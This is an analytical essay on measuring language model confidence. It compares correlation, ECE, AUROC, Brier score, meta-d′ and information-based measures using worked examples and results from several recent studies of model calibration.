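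In *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, Murphy (1995) used such splits to document "fundamental deficiencies" in the correlation as a measure of forecasting performance, and checked the size of the terms on real forecasts of rain probability and minimum temperature. Murphy concluded that a correlation or its square is not enough by itself to judge how good a forecaster is, or which of two is better.

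A model may not be fully calibrated even if both penalties are zero. Suppose its confidence is 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 on equal numbers of questions, and its accuracy at those levels is 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95. Mean confidence equals mean accuracy and the best-fitting line has a slope of 1, so both penalties are zero, but ECE is 0.07. The penalties capture only errors that a straight-line correction would remove. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) calls the two penalties unconditional and conditional miscalibration, and compares them with Mincer and Zarnowitz's 1969 decomposition of squared forecast errors.

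The formula holds for any two lists of numbers, but it describes calibration only when one list contains stated probabilities and the other contains right/wrong outcomes. An evaluator therefore can't treat the squared correlation between entropy confidence and soft accuracy as skill before penalties. In the example with confidence levels of 0.90 and 0.40 and 80% accuracy, that squared correlation is 0.35. With right/wrong outcomes in place of soft accuracy, the squared correlation is 0, the penalties are 0.39 and 0.14, and skill is −0.53.

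### Lucky guesses

An evaluator might use the correlation only to rank models, not to measure calibration. Correlating normalised entropy with correctness instead of soft accuracy avoids the built-in link between entropy and soft accuracy, but guessing then becomes a problem.

Suppose a model knows some of the answers on a four-option benchmark and guesses the rest at random. It gives a confidence of 1 when it knows and 0.25 when it guesses, so it is perfectly calibrated and always distinguishes knowledge from ignorance. A quarter of its guesses are nevertheless right, and these low-confidence successes reduce the correlation between confidence and correctness to

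r = √(1 − 1/(4a))

where a is the overall accuracy. The correlation is 0.41 at 30% accuracy, 0.61 at 40%, 0.80 at 70% and 0.85 at 90%. A weak model therefore gets a lower correlation than a strong one with exactly the same insight into what it knows. With questions that leave no chance of a lucky guess, both would have a correlation of 1.

Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, found this effect in people. In six experiments, school pupils and university students answered four-option mathematics questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Those who scored higher also seemed better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination). In simulations, however, the measures of discrimination fell further below their true values as test scores got lower, because low scorers guess more. The relationship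 therefore may not show that insight into one's own knowledge helps people learn. In a final experiment, scores and discrimination were related when people chose from a list of options, but not when they wrote their own answers.

Soft accuracy avoids this problem if a model spreads its probability evenly when it doesn't know the answer. Every guess then has a soft accuracy of 0.25, whether or not it would have been correct, and the correlation with confidence is 1 at any level of knowledge. This is an advantage over right/wrong scoring, but soft accuracy has the built-in link, which also favours accurate models, so neither version of the correlation allows a fair comparison of a weak model with a strong one.

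### Narrow ranges of confidence

The mix of questions also affects the correlation. The calibrated model that gave 0.90 on half the questions and 0.50 on the rest had a correlation with correctness of 0.44. On a harder benchmark, where its chances of being right are 60% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, the same model would have a correlation of 0.10. It is perfectly calibrated on both, but its confidence varies less on the harder benchmark because the questions are closer in difficulty. Correlations from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even for a single model.

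A model can also use a narrow range of confidence scores regardless of the questions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. The models also rated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The table gives the correlation between that confidence and correctness.

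| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |

A model with nearly constant confidence can still have a strong correlation with correctness, although Lee argues that such a model, for example DeepSeek V4, cannot. If a model stated a confidence of 89 for every right answer and 88 for every wrong one, its correlation would be 1. But Lee's claim is true if a model's confidence scores differ by as much as its chances of being right. Claude Fable 5 was right on about 87% of the matches, so its correctness had a standard deviation of 34 points, while its confidence scores had a standard deviation of 7. If those scores had differed by exactly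 as much as its chances of being right, the correlation would have been 0.21. The measured correlation of 0.12 is closer to that than to 1, so it is less disappointing than it looks.

A narrow range does not explain the negative correlations, as Lee notes for Gemini. Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, which rules out good calibration on this task. But the study used only three texts, and its correlations pool several versions of the prompt, so we can infer little from them about how these models behave elsewhere.

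### Averages over bins and subjects

Some evaluators average confidence and accuracy over groups of questions before they calculate the correlation, which can make a very weak relationship look nearly perfect. Suppose an evaluator sorts a very large number of answers by confidence into ten equal groups, and accuracy rises by one point from each group to the next, from 46% to 55%. Across individual answers, the correlation between group number and correctness is only 0.06, and AUROC is 0.53, barely better than chance. Across the ten group averages, the correlation is 1, because nearly all the variation in correctness is within the groups and averaging removes it.

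In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) correlated confidence with correctness on the same set of answers, first for individual questions and then for averages in ten bins. They asked four models, now several generations old, short factual questions without answer options, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation was between 0.23 and 0.58 for individual questions and between 0.89 and 1 for the bin averages.

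Averaging also hid the differences between models. The lowest correlation for individual answers was 0.23, for Mistral-7B on search-engine questions, and the highest was 0.58, for ChatGPT on questions about celebrities' parents. Averaging within bins raised these to 0.99 and 0.98. Ni and colleagues conclude that the models have a clear overall sense of what they know but lack fine detail. That is a fair description, but deciding whether to trust a single answer requires the fine detail.

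The same averaging raises correlations across school subjects, like those above 0.85 in the Indonesian study and above 0.9 in the Arabic one. If a model gave every answer in a subject the same confidence, such as 0.80 in history and 0.50 in physics, and was right at those rates, the correlation across subjects would be 1. But a student couldn't use the confidence to tell which half of the physics answers were wrong. Such a correlation can help a school choose which subjects to use a model for, but it gives no evidence about confidence within a subject. It doesn't show calibration either, because halving the confidence for every subject would leave the correlation at 1.

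### Meta-d′

Psychologists have long tried to separate insight into one's own answers from skill at the task. The two are linked because better evidence improves both answers and confidence judgements. In a standard model of two-choice tasks, the correlation between an ideal observer's confidence and correctness is 0.26 at 69% accuracy and 0.40 at 84% accuracy. The observer is calibrated and uses all the available evidence in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much evidence there is.

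Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, used data from people to confirm that the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness was among the measures, out of 17, that depended strongly on task performance. Measures that divide the observed value by the value expected from task performance depended only weakly on performance.

The best-known measure of this kind uses meta-d′. It starts from d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item, in units of standard deviation. Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative, and answers "positive" for 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones. On a normal curve, these percentages lie one standard deviation above and one below the middle, so d′ is 2. The rest of the procedure has three steps:

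1. Count how often the model gives each confidence rating to its right and wrong answers.
2. Find the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. This value is meta-d′.
3. Divide meta-d′ by d′. The result, called the M-ratio, is 1 if the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and lower if they lose some of it.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. Each model answered at least 10,000 items per task and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the ratings never reflected all of the available evidence.

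The deleted-word task shows why the division is useful. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, so a simple correlation between confidence and correctness would have strongly favoured it. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the researchers considered the differences too small to be meaningful in practice. On the speech-or-writing task, by contrast, GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.21 higher than DeepSeek's even though DeepSeek had the higher d′.

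The M-ratio has known weaknesses even on two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent research has challenged whether it is independent of task performance and of a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. It also assumes that evidence follows the bell-shaped distributions of the standard model. It doesn't measure calibration, because it is designed to remove the effect of ratings that are too high or too low overall.

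For most benchmarks, the larger obstacle is the number of options. Calculating d′ requires two kinds of item and two possible answers, so it doesn't work for a question with options A to D. Rahnev tested only two-choice data because most of the 17 measures apply only to such tasks. An evaluator could create a two-choice task by showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it is correct, but the result would describe confidence in those judgements, not in the choice among four options.

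Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, provides a warning about stretching the method. Early versions of the paper calculated M-ratios for trivia questions without answer options, treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item. This meant that d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio was always close to 1. The July 2026 version replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

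normalised information = (entropy of correctness − average entropy of correctness once confidence is known) / entropy of correctness

The normalised information is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it identifies every mistake, and it works with any number of options. In the ten-answer example, where all five answers are right in one group and two of five in the other, the entropy of correctness is 0.88 bits overall. Once confidence is known, the entropy is 0 in the first group and 0.97 bits in the second, or 0.49 on average. The normalised information is therefore 0.45. Halving the stated probabilities wouldn't change it, so, like the M-ratio, it doesn't measure calibration.

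Guessing also affects this measure. A model whose confidence perfectly separated its guesses from its other answers would score 0.33 at 40% accuracy on four-option questions and 0.63 at 70%. The formula also ignores direction, so confidence that was always higher on wrong answers would score as well as confidence that was always higher on right ones. Evaluators should therefore check the sign of the relationship separately.

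Scoring errors can distort even a sophisticated measure of confidence. Cacioli tested four models with up to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions and found normalised information ranging from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which more accurate models had less informative confidence, but the automated scoring had marked many correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. Correcting the scoring raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its normalised information from 0.33, the highest of the four, to 0.21. The inverse ranking weakened on these questions and disappeared on a second set.

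### Comparing models of similar accuracy

The correlation may still be useful for comparing two models that answer the same questions with similar accuracy, if the evaluator replaces soft accuracy with correctness. This removes the built-in link between soft accuracy and entropy, and guessing affects both models to a similar degree. If the models have equal accuracy and there are no ties, the Spearman correlation ranks them exactly as AUROC does.

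In Murphy's identity, the square of the Pearson correlation, r², is the skill that would remain if a straight-line correction removed both penalties. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, studied a related correlation for weather maps and interpreted its square as potential rather than actual skill. For two models with 70% accuracy and correlations of 0.60 and 0.40, a straight-line correction would bring the Brier scores to 0.13 and 0.18. A developer with enough labelled questions to fit the correction would have good reason to choose the first model, even if the second was better calibrated at the start.

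Rahnev's tests on people support the claim that the correlation responds to the quality of confidence. On a small share of trials, he lowered the confidence rating by one point for right answers and raised it by one point for wrong ones. The Pearson correlation fell, as it should. Like most of the 17 measures, it showed the change about as precisely as the more complicated ones.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a direct test on language models. The researchers asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. The table compares three ways of scoring the replies. Agreement is the share of questions on which the model said yes and was right, or said no and was wrong. Type-2 d′ applies the d′ calculation to the rates of yes replies on questions the model got right and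 on those it got wrong. The third score is the correlation between saying yes and being right, which can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Type-2 d′ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Gemini has the highest agreement, mainly because it was usually right and answered yes 96% of the time. If it had answered yes to every question, its agreement would have been higher still, at 92.7%. Answering yes this often does not inflate the correlation. Gemini and Claude have almost the same accuracy, and both the correlation and type-2 d′ put Claude ahead. The two measures differ slightly for GPT 5.2, which is less accurate. Its correlation is higher than Claude's, but its type-2 d′ is almost identical.

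The squares of these correlations are small. Replacing each yes or no with the accuracy observed for that reply would improve the Brier score by only 1.4% for Gemini and 4.4% for Claude, compared with stating the model's overall accuracy every time. The correlation correctly shows which model's replies are more informative, but neither model's replies would help much in finding its mistakes.

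## What happens when the measures are computed on the same answers

Murphy's identity shows that a confidence score can correlate well with correctness and still be badly calibrated, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. In several of the studies that compute both kinds of measure on the same answers, the score with the highest correlation or AUROC is not the one with the lowest calibration error.

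### Five confidence scores on 94 ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o on 94 quiz cases from a Korean medical society. Each case had images, a short clinical description and five possible answers. The models answered every case 20 times and stated a confidence from 0% to 100% with each reply. *Correction* (2026), published the following month, fixed the printed entropy formula, a footnote and one table cell, but changed no results.

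The researchers calculated five scores for each case:

- First stated confidence is the percentage in the first reply.
- Average stated confidence is the mean percentage over the replies that chose the most common answer.
- Agreement is the share of the 20 replies that chose the most common answer.
- Entropy confidence is calculated from the share of replies for each option.
- The hybrid score multiplies each option's share of replies by the average confidence stated for it, and takes the highest product.

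The table gives the results for Claude. The correlation is Spearman's correlation between each score and whether the corresponding answer was right. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Correlation | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stated confidence | 0.36 (0.17–0.53) | 0.706 | 0.340 (0.244–0.439) | 0.339 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.23 (0.03–0.42) | 0.636 | 0.284 (0.195–0.389) | 0.317 |
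| Entropy confidence | 0.31 (0.11–0.48) | 0.671 | 0.266 (0.191–0.375) | 0.288 |
| Agreement | 0.30 (0.11–0.48) | 0.668 | 0.304 (0.226–0.403) | 0.321 |
| Hybrid score | 0.30 (0.11–0.48) | 0.676 | 0.192 (0.133–0.307) | 0.259 |

First stated confidence has the highest correlation and AUROC, but the worst ECE and Brier score. The hybrid score has the best ECE and Brier score, although its correlation is slightly lower.

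The intervals are too wide to establish which score has the highest correlation. The top two values differ by 0.05, while each interval spans more than 0.35. Han and colleagues suspect that the first reply's advantage is due to chance, because Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.06 for first stated confidence and 0.25 for the average. The ECE values of 0.340 and 0.192 differ by more, but their intervals also overlap. Testing the difference directly, case by case, would be more informative than comparing the intervals.

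Part of the difference in ECE comes from the answers rather than the confidence scores. Claude's first reply was right in 48.9% of cases and its most common answer in 55.3%. If Claude was overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence was 0.83 for the first reply and 0.84 for the average. In that case, first stated confidence had the larger error mainly because the first replies were less accurate.

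None of the five scores gave useful probabilities for Claude without correction. Assigning every case a confidence of 55.3%, Claude's overall accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.247, better than the hybrid score's 0.259.

For GPT-5, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than either kind of stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.740 against 0.719 and 0.659. But agreement also had the highest ECE of the five scores, at 0.206, compared with 0.176 and 0.172 for the two kinds of stated confidence. Its Brier score was still slightly better than theirs, because the Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration.

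With 20 replies per case, the lowest ECE was 0.098, for GPT-5's hybrid score. This is hard to interpret because there were only 94 cases. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.12 if its answers fell evenly into ten bins, each with a true accuracy of 70%. This figure would be lower if most answers fell into one or two bins.

### Entropy confidence compared with agreement

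Entropy confidence had a lower ECE and Brier score than agreement for all four models. Han and colleagues infer that the spread of a model's replies gives better-calibrated confidence than the share of the most common answer alone. The table compares the two scores and also lists the accuracy of the most common answer.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, entropy confidence | AUROC, agreement | ECE, entropy confidence | ECE, agreement |
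|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.119 | 0.168 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.266 | 0.304 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.377 | 0.413 |

A simpler explanation is that entropy confidence is usually lower than agreement. With 20 replies and five options, if 16 replies choose one option and 4 choose another, agreement is 0.80 and entropy confidence is 0.69. At 19 to 1, they are 0.95 and 0.88. Entropy confidence is higher only when the replies split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9 between two options. Both scores are 1 when all the replies agree.

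As with the margin and the top probability, the measure with smaller values tends to give an overconfident model a lower ECE, even if it contains no more information. If Claude was overconfident in every bin, its mean agreement was 0.86. Multiplying every agreement score by 0.9 would lower the mean to 0.77 and ECE to about 0.22, as long as no bin became underconfident. That ECE is lower than the 0.266 for entropy confidence, although the multiplication uses no information about how the other replies were spread.

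The spread seems to add little information about correctness, since it does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 0.015, and agreement has the higher AUROC for two of the four models.

The hybrid score benefits from the same effect. It multiplies agreement by the average stated confidence, which is at most 100%, so the score can never exceed agreement. If 12 of 20 replies choose an option with an average stated confidence of 80%, the option scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. For a calibrated model, this multiplication would create underconfidence. The hybrid score may also contain some extra information, since its AUROC for Gemini was 0.826, compared with 0.790 for agreement. But Han and colleagues designed it after seeing these data, and they note that it needs testing on other cases.

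The correlation does better when comparing models than when comparing scores. With entropy confidence, the Spearman correlations were 0.48 for Gemini, 0.43 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o, which is also the order from lowest to highest ECE. The two orders probably agree because of differences in accuracy. The models' mean entropy confidence was similar, between 0.82 and 0.85, so if they were overconfident in every bin, the less accurate models necessarily had larger calibration errors.

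A fairer comparison of entropy confidence with agreement would first convert both to probabilities in the same way. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) does this for other confidence scores, partly because some do not lie between 0 and 1.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar check with long answers. Entropy and perplexity, a measure based on the probability of the generated text, had the lowest calibration errors. Both were among the scores that needed conversion, which might have given them an advantage, but they remained the best after the researchers converted all the other scores too. This is better evidence for entropy than the ultrasound comparison, but writing long answers is a different task from choosing among fixed options.

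### Entropy and letter probabilities on exam questions

Han and colleagues estimated entropy from repeated replies. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy of the answer token with the probability of the chosen option letter. In 2024, the researchers tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. The two measures had almost identical AUROCs, both 0.82 with GPT-4 and both 0.87 with GPT-4o.

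This is expected when models rarely give more than two options much probability. If only two options have any probability, entropy depends only on the larger of the two, so both measures rank the questions in the same order. They can differ only when the remaining probability is spread more widely on some questions than on others.

Bentegeac and colleagues did not report a calibration error for entropy, so their study does not establish whether entropy confidence is better calibrated than top probability. They reported one for the letter probability and for the models' stated confidence. For some of the larger models, stated confidence had the lower calibration error, although it was much worse at identifying wrong answers. With GPT-4o, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the letter probability.

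This is probably because the models typically stated a confidence of at least 90%, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so nearly constant confidence at about that level was bound to look well calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.10, the same as it would have got by stating 89% every time.

The letter probabilities of Gemma 2 9B had the opposite problem. Their AUROC was 0.74, so they contained useful information about which answers were right. But their Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the score from assuming a 50% chance for every answer.

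*Reinforcement Inference* reports entropy and top probability for DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, but its entropy figures are probably the negative logarithm of the top probability. For right answers, the mean and standard deviation of the reported entropy match those of the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability to six decimal places. The correct option is also the top option on those questions, so the true mean entropy would be higher unless the model always divided its probability equally among the options with nonzero probability.

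The top-probability figures can be used to calculate both correlation and calibration on the same answers. Mean top probability was 0.554 for right answers and 0.249 for wrong ones. With the reported standard deviations, these means give a Pearson correlation of 0.44 between top probability and correctness.

Yet without correction, the probabilities were little better than a constant estimate. Their mean was 0.434, while the model answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, so ECE must be at least 0.17. Their Brier score was 0.236, compared with 0.239 for assigning 0.607 to every answer. A linear correction to the probabilities would lower their score to 0.192.

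The model's underconfidence may partly reflect how the test worked. On law questions, its accuracy rose from 16% on the first attempt to 66% after the researchers re-asked the questions it had been uncertain about. Some of the first replies may have failed for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

### Choosing between models

The choice of model can also depend on which measure is used. The table adds AUROC to the English calibration errors from Zhou and colleagues' multilingual test.

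| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.782 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.711 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.747 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.738 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.647 |

The model rankings by expected calibration error (ECE) and by AUROC have a rank correlation of 0.52. LLaMA3 does well on both measures and Olmo3 is last on both, but DeepSeek is second best on ECE and second worst on AUROC. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would prefer DeepSeek to Qwen2.5, even though Qwen2.5's confidence is a much better guide to which answers to check.

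Madrid-García and colleagues found a similar difference between models on their 52 patient cases. Among the models that return a probability for each option directly, Clef had the lowest ECE, at 0.066, and GPT-6 Luna had the highest AUROC, at 0.876, with an ECE of 0.113. A user who accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.90 would get 22 answers from Luna, one of them wrong, and 5 from Clef, all correct. At that cut-off, Luna's probabilities would be more useful for reducing the number of cases a doctor must check.

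With only 52 answers spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.15, so Clef's 0.066 is probably partly due to chance.

### Corrections that improve calibration and weaken discrimination

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE and AUROC together because uninformative confidence can have an ECE of zero, and because some corrections improve one measure but worsen the other.

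In the earlier example of six questions, the right answers had confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the wrong ones had 0.85 and 0.55. Suppose an evaluator puts the four highest scores in one bin and the other two in a second, then replaces each score with its bin's accuracy. The first four scores become 0.75 and the others 0.50. On these questions, ECE falls from 0.11 to 0, but AUROC also falls, from 0.75 to 0.63, because right and wrong answers in the same bin now have the same score.

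The study of long answers found this pattern in practice. Replacing scores with the accuracy of their bin minimised ECE but reduced AUROC.

Zhou and colleagues found that the loss can outweigh the gain. They developed a method for estimating a model's confidence from several of its intermediate layers, chosen separately for each language. They then compared two ways of correcting the resulting probabilities for LLaMA3.

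| Correction | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.043 | 0.734 | 0.197 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.031 | 0.691 | 0.205 |

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from confidence to accuracy, so it can map many different scores to the same value. It gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling but a lower AUROC and a worse Brier score, so an evaluator who compared the two by ECE alone would have chosen the less useful probabilities.

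### Stated confidence and sampling agreement on open questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three confidence signals from five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The questions covered facts and mathematics and had no answer options, so the results may not carry over to multiple-choice tests. The first signal was the model's stated confidence, chosen from five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea". The second was agreement among ten sampled answers. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model answers. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, rather than whether they would be right.

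Each signal was first scored on a different set of questions, because not every signal was usable on all of them. The resulting ECEs were close, between 0.036 and 0.043, but they aren't directly comparable. The table gives the results for the 842 questions with all three signals, using ten bins.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
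| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has less than half the calibration error of sampling agreement, but agreement has twice the resolution, which outweighs its larger calibration error and gives it the best Brier score. By Murphy's identity, the correlation with correctness is about 0.39 for stated confidence and at least 0.52 for agreement. In this test, choosing by correlation or by Brier score would have led to agreement, but choosing by ECE would not.

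The low ECE of stated confidence doesn't mean a user could trust the confidence as the models stated it. The scores in the table appear to be corrected values, fitted separately for each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations, the corrected stated confidence never exceeded 0.50. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the replies across the study were 90 or more, although the models were right on 28% of the 842 questions.

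The correction also gives stated confidence some resolution simply because some question sets are harder than others. Stating a model's average accuracy on each set would be enough to produce it. All three signals gain resolution this way, so agreement's advantage over stated confidence within a single question set is probably more than twofold.
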